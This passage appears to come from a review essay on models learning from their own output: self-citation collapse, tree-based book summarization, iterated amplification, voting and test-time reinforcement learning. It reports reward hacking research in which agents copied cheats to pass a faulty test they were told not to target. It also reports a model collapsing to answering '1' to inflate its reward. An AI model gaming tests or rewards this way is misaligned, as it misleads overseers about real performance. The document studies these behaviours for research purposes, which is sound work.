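Collapse here means a loss of variety, and the remaining answer may be reasonable. But it isn't always the answer that was most popular at the start. For a question about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers and in none of the last. Nine runs of a question about Twitch streamers ended with different lists, so chance strongly influenced which names remained. Druck and Smith found no collapse in control runs without self-written articles.

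Replacing one original reference with a self-written article could be enough to make a question collapse. This happened for 22.8% of the comparison questions, compared with 28.7% when self-written articles replaced every reference. After that single replacement, answers cited a given self-written article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for original references that a detector classified as AI-written and 7.4% for those it classified as human-written.

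Self-written articles kept their advantage when Druck and Smith accounted for rated quality. GPT-5.2 had rated these articles higher than the others on most of eight qualities, especially on how directly they answered the question. Among references with top marks for directness, relevance and organization, the figures were still 38.2% for self-written articles and 13.3% for originals. In a regression that included all eight ratings, self-written articles had an advantage of 26 percentage points, while AI-written originals showed no advantage.

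This is good evidence that models rely heavily on such articles, but weaker evidence that they prefer their own style. Each article expanded an answer the model had just assembled from the other references, so it could support almost any sentence in the next answer. The rating for thoroughness may capture only part of that advantage. Models also tend to favor their own text when judging, but Druck and Smith acknowledge they can't separate style from agreement with the content. Giving one model's articles to another would help, but they leave that for later work.

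The set-up resembles real search in some ways. The original references were pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026, and the detector classified 38.9% of the ones ChatGPT cited as at least partly AI-written. The Search design also made self-written articles compete with the originals for retrieval. But each pool covered only one question, and only the model added articles to it, almost 30 over 30 rounds. Real search engines may also filter out near-duplicates. The 75% figure therefore describes a nearly closed loop and isn't a forecast for the web.

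Models can pick up behavior from their input, as well as facts and opinions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents also copied cheats presented as their own. When the record showed a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, and all 84 did when the record attributed it to a teammate. Agents may not have copied the cheat only because it seemed to be allowed, since it also gave them a working method and many copied it even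 when a reviewer had rejected it. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem in the same conversation. On the new problem, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

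## What happened when a summarizer was trained on its own summaries?

The models in the previous section had finished training before they read their own output. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with its own summaries as input and described in detail what went wrong. They used GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the quality of its summaries is now mostly of historical interest, but their account is still the fullest one for a trained pipeline.

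The researchers chose books because people can hardly supervise book summarization directly. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as summarizing one short piece. In the labeling time the project used, labelers could have summarized at most about 2,000 books. Splitting the books let people give feedback on short pieces instead, but also meant a model would write nearly all the text above the bottom level.

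### How the tree works

A script cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one in at most 128 tokens. These are the *leaves* of the tree. The script then joins 10 to 13 leaf summaries at a time and the model summarizes each group, which gives about 20 summaries at the next level. Above that, the model combines up to eight summaries at a time until only one remains. Books usually need three levels above the leaves, and occasionally more. The final summary has at most 384 tokens, so it is over 300 times shorter than a 120,000-token book.

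The same model writes the summaries at every level. For each summary, it also reads as many of its earlier summaries from the same level as fit, so that the new one follows on from them. The input for every leaf after the first therefore includes both the novelist's text and the model's own, and the model's share grows until the available space is full. This is probably why the shift was worse later in a book as well as higher in the tree.

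Each round of training followed the usual recipe for learning from human feedback, except that a model had written much of the input:

1. An existing model summarized books from the leaves upwards.
2. The team picked one task from the tree, such as combining a dozen leaf summaries.
3. A labeler read those model-written summaries and wrote the next one, or chose the better of two attempts by the model in training.
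4. The team trained the model on the labelers' summaries or, through a reward model, on their choices.

Suppose model A wrote the input in step 1 and step 4 produces model B. B has learned to combine A's summaries, but when it runs the whole tree it has to combine its own. If B writes the input for the next round, that round produces a model C, which has learned from B's summaries but also has to combine its own. This is why the upper levels fell outside the earlier training data after every round. The mismatch would shrink only if successive models came to write alike.

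Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap a little. In the full-tree version, the model wrote new summaries at one level and was then trained to combine them at the next, so that step did use its own current text. But everything at lower levels came from trees prepared in advance, and the reward model had been trained on comparisons on older inputs.

### From the first leaves to the full tree

Wu and colleagues trained from the bottom up because the upper levels depend on decent summaries from below. They began with the *first leaves*, the opening passages of each book. Once the summaries of these passages looked reasonable, they moved to the *first subtree*, which adds the single task of combining those summaries. Finally, they trained on tasks from the *full tree*. They moved to the next stage whenever the model seemed good enough, and they describe these decisions as ad hoc.

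They noticed that extra training on the leaves generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. This training also changed the upper level's input, so the ratings could well have fallen if unfamiliar text had been the main problem. Better input apparently outweighed any harm from unfamiliar input. However, the same model did both jobs, so practice on the leaves may also have made it better at combining summaries.

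To test the finished models, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 for over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for over 15%. Some human summaries scored no higher, but people did much better on average.

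Summaries of whole books also got much lower ratings than summaries of single pieces. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. The standards were different too, because labelers judged the book summaries against a book they knew and not just against the model's input.

Training on the first subtree alone worked about as well as training on the full tree, which is surprising if the shift was severe. A model trained only on the first subtree had combined only leaf summaries from the beginning of a book, but it then had to combine summaries of summaries, including ones from the end of a book. Either the tasks were similar enough for the skill to carry over, or training higher in the tree had its own problems.

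It certainly had some problems. The last 175-billion-parameter model, trained on more full-tree data, was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why full-tree training disappointed them:

- Tuning the training settings for such a large model cost too much, so they did little of it.
- Input summaries got worse higher up the tree. Labelers agreed with each other less when the input was incoherent, so training there too early gave the model a noisier signal.
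- Leaves make up roughly nine tenths of the tasks in a tree but only about a third of those in the reinforcement learning. The best full-tree model had in fact become worse at the lower levels and better at the upper ones. But the final model got lower ratings at every level, so a trade-off of this kind probably doesn't explain its decline.

The team acknowledges that most of these reasons don't explain why *more* data would make a model worse. They could not rule out a bug in the training code or chance differences between training runs. The supervised model and the reward model had not become much worse at the lower levels, so the team suspected a problem in the reinforcement learning.

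This model is therefore poor evidence that a summarizer degrades when it trains on its own summaries. Wu and colleagues planned for the shift but did not measure it systematically. One way to measure it would be to give a model two equally accurate and complete sets of summaries, one it wrote itself and one written by the model whose summaries it trained on. If it did worse with its own, the cause would be the unfamiliar text. Without such a test, nobody can separate the effect of unfamiliar input from that of bad input.

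### What one more level costs

Results on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, give a rough idea of how much information is lost when summaries are summarized again. Wu and colleagues gave a separate question-answering model only the summaries and compared its answers with reference answers using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score was 21.03 when the model was given the joined summaries from the level just below the top, and 18.47, about 12% lower, when it was given only the single top summary.

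Errors in the last step contribute to that drop, but the top summary is also shorter than the summaries it combines. On another set of books, the joined summaries from one level down averaged 719 tokens, while a top summary can have no more than 384, so even a perfect writer would have had to leave out some answers.

The team also tried including the question in the prompt at every level, so that the model could select relevant details. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could then be answered correctly from the top of the tree, compared with 10 of 100 for ordinary summaries. The team graded this small sample themselves, and a substantial share of the questions seemed to belong to a different book. Still, including the question preserved much more of the needed information, so a large part of the loss in ordinary summaries probably came from dropping the wrong details.

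### Where the artifacts came from

Some artifacts began as local errors that carried over into higher-level summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". As with the burned letter, the model couldn't correct this at the next level. It made the mistake while summarizing Austen's own text, so unfamiliar text wasn't the cause.

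The most prominent complaint was that the model confused characters. It attributed one person's actions to another, got relationships wrong, and sometimes called the protagonist by the name of a minor character or even the author. Wu and colleagues blame unclear pronouns and long dialogues, and think that joining summaries probably made the confusion worse. A "she" that is clear in one summary may seem to refer to someone else when another summary comes before it.

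Other artifacts came from the model's prior knowledge. When the team gave it a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters, including Voldemort, had new names, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". When it summarized a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, it included characters from the original trilogy who are not in the prequel. A model can make this kind of mistake without a pipeline. In a pipeline, prior knowledge may even repair errors, since a model that has learned a famous plot might correct a false summary of it. But prior knowledge will introduce errors when the text differs from what the model learned.

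Reinforcement learning produced a different kind of artifact, a strong preference for summaries that opened with "[X] reflects", where X is a character. The team had at first considered starting each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's model. After seeing this preference, they always started from the latest supervised model, even when a better one from reinforcement learning was available, which kept each round from building on the stylistic drift of the last. The drift came from optimization, so a model that never read its own summaries could develop it too. But if a dozen leaf summaries all open in the same way, the model may well copy the pattern when it summarizes them at the next level, as models did with their own earlier answers in the previous section.

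Labelers also complained that the summaries missed the point of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Strictly speaking, this is missing information rather than an artifact, and it can happen in a tree even when every step works reasonably well, because an important theme may consist of details that are each too small for a chapter summary.

### Merging summaries or updating one

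A model can also summarize a book by keeping one running summary and revising it after each new passage. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this method, *incremental updating*, with *hierarchical merging*, which uses the tree of summaries without the special training. They prompted existing models to do both.

The researchers bought 100 recent books, averaging 190,000 tokens, for which they could find no summaries online. Four proofreaders who had not read the books marked whatever they found confusing in GPT-4's summaries. They marked 840 errors in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The most common error was mentioning a person, place or object without enough explanation, such as "a mysterious man" who is never named. This happened about 7.3 times per 100 sentences with updating and 3.7 with merging. Merging did better on every type of error except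 contradictions, where the two methods were nearly equal.

Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 look for the same errors, which let them test more models. Checks by the proofreaders suggested that it was about as precise as they were. The score is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found no error:

| Model | Tokens per passage | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
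| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

The number of rewrites probably explains part of this gap. An average book has about 93 passages of 2,048 tokens, so a detail from the opening has to survive some 92 updates. With passages of 88,000 tokens it has to survive two, and Claude 2's score for updating rose by more than 12 points. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which deals with merging search results, notes that reducing $N$ pieces to $M$ one merge at a time can rewrite early text as many as $N - M$ times, whereas merging in layers, as a tree does, rewrites it only about $\log(N/M)$ times. For example, merging 64 pieces into one in pairs rewrites each piece 6 times instead of up to 63.

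Chang and colleagues emphasize a different reason. At each update, the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary, and weaker models follow such complicated instructions poorly. With larger passages, the model makes fewer of these decisions but also sees more of the story at once, so we can't use the result for Claude 2 to distinguish between the explanations.

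The score measures coherence, not truth, so a clear summary of the wrong events could get full marks. Summaries from every configuration also contained factual errors, such as giving a character the wrong mother. Readers also wanted more than coherence. The proofreaders preferred the updated summaries for detail in 83% of comparisons and the merged ones in 11%, but their overall preferences were fairly close, at 44% for updated and 54% for merged. Researchers continued to use both methods, for example in *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a test of summaries about particular aspects of a story.

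### Training a running summary

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) tested training more recently, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model read scientific papers in up to 25 chunks of 500 tokens each, updating a summary of at most 500 tokens as it went. A second copy of the model then answered multiple-choice questions from the final summary alone. It gained a point for each correct answer, lost a third of a point for each wrong one, and could decline to answer.

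One version of the summarizer learned by imitating ideal summaries that a newer model had written. Others learned by reinforcement learning on chains of their own summaries. Unlike the book summarizer, where every summary was a separate task, these versions got credit at each step for how useful their summaries proved later. The full method also rewarded the model at every step for keeping useful information and for staying close to what it had read. GPT-4.1 checked the claims in the final summaries against the papers:

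| Training | Claims the paper supports | Claims it contradicts | Question score | Score on early details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only prompting | 98.0% | 0.5% | 31.3 | 17.4 |
| Imitating ideal summaries | 75.0% | 11.6% | 38.8 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, final task only | 98.4% | 0.7% | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, full method | 97.5% | 1.1% | 66.4 | 48.6 |

The imitating model's results fit the theory of compounding errors well. It was trained on ideal summaries but then had to update its own. It did better than the untrained model on the questions overall but worse on details from chunks 3 to 7, which had to stay in the summary through 13 to 22 further updates. Jeong and colleagues conclude that its errors compounded.

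They may well be right, but the comparison has gaps. They don't report how accurate the same model is when it updates an ideal summary, which would show how much its own summaries lowered its accuracy. They also built the imitation data with access to the answers, so the ideal summaries may have taught the model to write things it couldn't have known from its input. In a second task, tracking a user's wishes through a conversation, the imitating model supported 83.7% of its claims and the untrained one 84.4%, so there was hardly any damage. Reinforcement learning also differed from imitation in what it rewarded, so practice on the model's own summaries was only one of the differences between them.

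The untrained model's summaries mostly lost information without becoming false. After as many as 25 updates, 98% of its claims were still true to the paper, but the copy declined to answer 68% of the questions. When the model could use 2,000 tokens instead of 500, its question score rose from 31.3 to 64.3, so length may also explain much of the drop at the top of the book tree.

### When the whole book fits

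GPT-3 needed a tree of summaries because it could not read a whole book at once, but many models now can. *Attention Flows* (2026) used nine models, each able to read more than 500,000 tokens, to summarize 150 novels, the longest of which had 488,101 tokens. Summarizing a book in a single pass avoids the shift between levels because there are no intermediate summaries, but it doesn't always give a better summary.

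Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* that splitting a text avoids the errors a model makes on very long inputs, but hides connections between the pieces and adds a step in which the model can combine the results badly. They tested texts of 128,000 tokens with a single layer of splitting. Llama 3.1 70B's summaries scored 0.19 on ROUGE when it processed the text in one pass. Splitting the text into pieces of 8,000 tokens raised the score to 0.28, while pieces of 1,000 tokens lowered it to 0.16.

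Splitting the text did not help with a task that depended on connections across it. Llama had to work out which character's name was missing from a script. It was right 18% of the time in a single pass, 17% with pieces of 64,000 tokens and 4% with pieces of 1,000. Small pieces may also explain some of the confusion about characters in the 2021 book summaries, which started from passages of about 600 tokens.

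ROUGE only counts words shared with a reference summary. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) also compared individual facts with those in summaries by experts. On novels averaging 133,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 42.2 with a tree and 35.2 in a single pass. The model could read only 128,000 tokens, so the single pass missed the end of longer books, which put it at a small disadvantage. When the summaries were compared with the book itself, the two methods scored almost the same, at 57.8 and 57.9. With the smaller 8-billion-parameter model, the tree's summaries were closer to the experts' but less faithful to the book. The tree seems to have helped these models cover the important events without making their summaries more accurate.

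These models date from 2024, and newer ones handle long inputs better. However, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found frequent hallucinations in book-length contexts, with faithfulness scores from 0.151 to 0.674 on a scale up to 1. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), Fu, Conde and colleagues had recent models summarize well-known books either from the full text or from memory. The full text generally led to more detailed summaries, but for some books the summaries from memory scored better, so good results on famous novels don't prove that a model processed the text well.

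How much errors matter also depends on how the summaries are used. *DTCRS* (2026) builds trees of summaries to help a model answer questions about long documents, and cites earlier work in which slight hallucinations in such summaries had little effect on the answers.

A model that merges summaries in a tree can also be given text from the book. Wu and colleagues had wanted the model and the labelers to consult the original text when summaries were confusing, but GPT-3 could not read enough at once. Ou and Lapata tried something similar by adding important sentences from the book to the summaries at every merge. For novels, this raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score against the experts' summaries from 42.2 to 45.6. In a manual check of one novel, the share of correct claims rose from 59% to 73%. The book's sentences may let the model correct a false summary, although one novel is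 too few to be confident about the size of the gain in correct claims.

They also tried replacing the summaries with sentences from the book, so that the model didn't read its own writing until it wrote the final summary. This should have helped if unfamiliar text were the main problem, but the score against the experts' summaries fell to 23.5, and only 49% of the claims about the hand-checked novel were correct. Some measures of agreement with the source did improve, as expected for summaries built from its sentences. The extracts used many words on single scenes, while the model's own summaries covered more of the plot in the same space. For these models, that extra coverage apparently mattered more than any harm from reading their own text.

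## Can a model learn from a teacher built out of copies of itself?

The book summarizer's own text entered its training mainly as input. People supplied the target summaries and the judgments, and a script decided how to split each book. In iterated amplification, a person decides how to split each question, and the training targets are built from the model's own answers. Christiano and colleagues proposed the method for tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge well, such as designing a city's transit system, where the results might take ten years to appear.

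$\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ denotes the team of a person $H$ and several copies of the model $X$. As $X$ learns from the team's answers, a team built from the improved copies should do better than the previous team.

One of their test tasks, for example, can be pictured as 64 boxes, each holding a slip with the number of a box, with no number used twice. The question is which box you reach if you start at box 5 and follow 13 slips. $H$ splits 13 into 6 + 6 + 1 and asks $X$ where six slips lead from box 5. If $X$ answers 40, $H$ asks where six slips lead from box 40. If $X$ then answers 22, $H$ looks at the slip in box 22, and the number on it becomes the target for the original question. $X$ then learns to answer the 13-slip question without splitting it.

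### How the training runs

Four processes run in parallel:

1. The program draws a question $Q$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $H$ answers it with help from $X$, and the program records each subquestion, each subanswer and the final answer.
2. A second model, $H'$, trains on these records to predict what $H$ would ask and conclude.
3. $H'$ takes the place of $H$ and answers many more questions with help from $X$. The program stores each question with its final answer.
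4. $X$ trains on the stored pairs.

The output of $X$ therefore affects training in two ways. It becomes input to $H'$, and it helps determine the targets that $X$ learns. If $X$ wrongly answers 41 in the example above, the next question from $H'$ will be about the wrong box, and $X$ will probably train on a wrong answer to the 13-slip question.

The first route is why $H'$ needs continual retraining. $X$ starts out answering at random, so $H$ mostly deals with useless subanswers in the early records and combines good ones in later records. Like DAgger, process 1 keeps supplying $H$'s decisions about $X$'s current output.

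The choice of questions also matters, because if $X$ trained only on 13-slip questions, the 6-slip subquestions would fall outside its training data. Christiano and colleagues chose $\mathcal{D}$ so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of also appearing as a top-level question. For example, questions about two or three slips came up as often as questions about 32 to 63 slips. For a realistic task, the designer would have to work out which subquestions people will ask and add them to $\mathcal{D}$.

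### What the experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues tested five tasks: following the slips, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, adding up a function's values over a pattern of inputs, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding which tree in a forest a point belongs to. A hand-written algorithm served as $H$. They compared the results with ordinary supervised training on correct answers.

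Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to $H$ per task, whereas supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Computation per question roughly doubled, because the program had to run the team to produce each target.

They also measured accuracy by *recursion depth*, the number of times a question has to be split before only simple look-ups remain. $X$ was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate at each depth than $X$ was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. Even so, errors did not compound. For two or three slips, $H'$ can look up every slip without help from $X$, so the team's accuracy quickly approached 100%. $X$ then learned these answers, which gave the team accurate subanswers for the next level.

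Several features of the set-up probably helped. Look-ups always returned the truth, so the lowest level of the recursion was exact. $H$ could also detect some mistakes. In the network task, it checked that a proposed first step was connected to the starting point, and returned a question mark if the subanswers were inconsistent. In the drift model's terms, such checks lower $\lambda$. The subanswers also came from an average of $X$ over about 1,000 recent training batches (*Polyak averaging*) instead of its latest version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable without slowing it much.

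These tasks leave the main concerns about distribution shift untested. A box number has no style or tone, and it can't be vague or half right, so $H'$ could never misread a subanswer the way a summarizer can misread who "she" refers to. Because $H$ was an algorithm, every question also had an exact decomposition. The program made the problems harder whenever $X$ matched at least 85% of its teacher's answers. That rule measures agreement with the teacher, so on a task without known answers it would not reveal a mistake that $X$ and its teacher shared.

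### How quickly errors multiply

Suppose the team needs five subanswers, each is wrong 2% of the time, and one wrong subanswer makes the result wrong. The team is then wrong $1 - 0.98^5 = 9.6\%$ of the time. If $X$ learns to imitate the team perfectly and the next team uses five of $X$'s answers, that team is wrong about 40% of the time.

Now suppose that three copies answer each subquestion and the team takes the majority. If the copies make mistakes independently, and two wrong copies always agree, the majority is wrong with probability

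$$3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which is about 0.12% when $p$ is 2%. The team's error rate is then about 0.6% after one round and 0.05% after two.

| Error rate of the team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per subquestion | 9.6% | 40% | 92% |
| Majority of three, always independent | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.0004% |
| Majority of three, but after round 1 all copies repeat the mistakes in their training data | 0.6% | 2.9% | 14% |

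The last row is my reason for caution about the second.

Copies that have trained on the same wrong answer are likely to repeat it together, and a vote can't remove a mistake that all of them make. A real model probably falls between the two rows, since it doesn't reproduce every random mistake in its training data. Even when mistakes are independent, with five subanswers and three votes on each, errors shrink only if $p$ starts below about 7%. If $p$ starts at 10%, it grows to about 13% in the first round.

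Paul Christiano had described this problem in 2016 and called the task of solving it *reliability amplification*. He proposed sampling three agents, having them discuss a decision and each propose an action, and then letting them vote on which proposals were acceptable. If each agent has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of failing, two fail together with a probability of only about $3\varepsilon^2$. The important case is therefore a single bad agent, whose proposal the other two have to recognize as bad.

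Christiano pointed out several ways in which this is harder than repeating a calculation on three computers:

- There may be many good answers. If an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good answers don't support one another, a vote can't find the bad one.
- A long task needs a shared plan. If the agents have three different plans and the group follows one, the other two agents may be unable to continue it when its author fails.
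- A bad agent that is much more capable than the others may persuade them.
- Time spent on criticizing proposals is time not spent on the task.

Voting therefore costs some capability. Say that splitting a task gains $\Delta'$ in capability and multiplies the error rate by $R'$, while a round of voting loses $\Delta$ and divides the error rate by $R$. Cancelling the extra errors takes $\log R' / \log R$ rounds of voting, so the combination makes progress only if

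$$\Delta' > \Delta\,\frac{\log R'}{\log R}.$$

Christiano considered this plausible but not certain. The argument also assumes that an agent's failures are random and don't depend on the question. If the agent fails nearly every time on some questions, voting makes failure on those questions even more likely. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem.

### When the copies agree on a wrong answer

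Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make this distinction precise. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $\rho$. The chance that a vote among $m$ samples differs from the model's more common answer is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2},$$

so more votes quickly remove this kind of error. But if $\rho$ is below one half, the more common answer is wrong, and more votes only make the wrong result more certain. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time is wrong in 60% of single answers, 65% of three-way votes and about 98% of votes among 101 samples. Without outside information, nobody can generally tell a confident wrong majority from a confident right one.

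Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 97% agreement between two closely related Llama models on multiple-choice questions, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same developer tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models.

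Voting can still work very well when each step is easy. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a voting system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. That output became part of the next call's input, and this happened about a million times.

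For each move, the program kept sampling answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three would give about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made no mistakes.

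Errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but this happened much more often when the program accepted long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed many of the shared mistakes, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER is good evidence that a pipeline can stay stable for a very long time, but its task was unusually favourable. The researchers supplied the decomposition and the strategy, every move had one correct answer, and no model trained on the results. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a theory in which splitting work and cross-checking it keep errors near zero, and notes that MAKER has a similar structure. The theory does not cover general debate between models, where a message can be persuasive but wrong.

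### What happens over many rounds of training

The simplest teacher built from copies of a model is a vote among them. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model answers the same question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and trains to give that answer more often. The method doesn't break the question into parts, so it tests only part of iterated amplification, but it shows what happens when a model repeatedly learns from its own majority answers.

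A model that learns from copies of itself can fail completely. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which a small Qwen3 model learned to answer "1" to almost every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 because the copies' answers matched more and more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more common in the next vote. Wrong majorities were also much more frequent on harder questions. The proposed remedy is to give more weight to answers that an outside tool has verified.

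Other results are less extreme. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) cites a method that improved at first but collapsed in longer runs. Filtering for consistent answers delayed the collapse. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority answers fell to 35.06% by the fifth round, but the questions also became harder, so the fall doesn't prove that earlier errors caused later ones. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds. However, that method selects which labels to train on, and three rounds may be too few to reveal a slow decline.

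In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) followed the process for much longer. They trained small models on easy problems with correct answers, had them answer slightly harder ones, and added those answers to the training data before the next round. For addition with the digits written in reverse, this worked without filtering out any answers, and a model first trained on numbers of up to 16 digits learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

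Training failed on harder tasks without a filter. Mistakes in one round led to worse answers in the next, which Lee and colleagues call an *error avalanche*. After seven rounds of training on multiplication, accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers was only 13.7%. They then trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. After 31 rounds, combining this vote with a filter that removed suspiciously short answers gave nearly perfect multiplication of numbers with up to nine digits. In a maze task, training on answers that three models agreed on extended the paths they could solve from nine steps to 30.

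This vote had two advantages over a vote among copies of one model. The five models were trained separately, so their mistakes differed more, and the program could discard a question when they disagreed. An agent in the middle of a task usually can't skip a subquestion.

Lee and colleagues also deliberately added mistakes to the training data. The models tolerated them up to a certain level and then collapsed, as the 7% limit in the example above would suggest. They tolerated more mistakes in later rounds. Realistic mistakes, such as dropped digits, did more damage than random numbers. Over time, models became less likely to correct the specific mistakes they had trained on, but they often still did well on new problems. This supports a position between the last two rows of the table.

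### Can people split up real problems?

Iterated amplification also depends on whether people can break hard questions into useful parts. *Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve complex problems by splitting them into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing the larger problem. The research organization Ought (2020) tested a version of this idea without any AI.

In an experiment by Ought, one person read a film review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations. Another person added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true.

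| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims, with quotations for each | 69% |

These figures are biased upward, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments separately for each row after seeing the results. With other rules, accuracy for the split arguments fell as low as 55%, while rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought could not say whether splitting a claim into subclaims helped more than quotations alone.

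One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. In the quoted passages, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. Evidence of their age was scattered through the review and would not fit into a 200-character quotation. This supports the objection that some tasks do not decompose, because the meaning depends on the whole. Ought replied that larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the critic's own words should help, but it had not yet tested these changes.

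Some critics also doubt that people who each work briefly can replace one person who has spent a long time learning a subject. *Solving math problems by relay* describes a 2018 experiment in which programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each and then passed their notes and code to someone new. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. Progress was easier when the notes set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, so better notes may reduce some of the inefficiency. One of the organizers thought the experiment provided little evidence about factored cognition in general, since the choice of problems, teams or software could explain the result.

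Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, $X$ can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, and they avoid the internal politics of a human organization. $X$ may also end up solving the problem as a whole, because it learns only the team's answers, not how the team split the work. This is a strong reply to the complaint about efficiency, but it is weaker for tasks where splitting loses essential context, because the team must beat $X$ by more than $X$ loses when it imitates the team.

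### Language models as their own teachers

Several recent methods use parts of iterated amplification with language models, usually with more outside help. In *D-CORE* (2026), a model splits a task that requires tools, solves the parts, and trains on the combined solution. No stronger model teaches it, but it sees reference solutions when it splits the task, and these references mattered most for splitting the task well. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes questions that a model failed when it had no subquestions as hints, and trains the model to answer them directly. The model that writes the hints learns from questions with known answers. *LADDER* (2025) has a model generate progressively simpler versions of a problem and learn from them, without human labels.

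The teacher can also be a single copy of the model that reasons at length, instead of a team of copies. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Zhang and Parkes in which a model solves addition problems step by step and then trains to give the answers without the steps. Repeating this took the model from adding six-digit numbers to adding 24-digit ones.

Deep Cogito applies a similar idea to much larger models under the name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) describes models with up to 671 billion parameters that are trained to anticipate the results of their own reasoning. The company reports that the largest one matched a leading DeepSeek model while using 60% shorter reasoning. The method differs considerably from the 2018 proposal because no person splits the questions. The company published scores only for finished models, so readers can tell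 that the training worked but not whether errors grew or shrank between rounds.

Iterated amplification is one of several *scalable oversight* methods, which aim to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that humans can't easily judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such a method in production.

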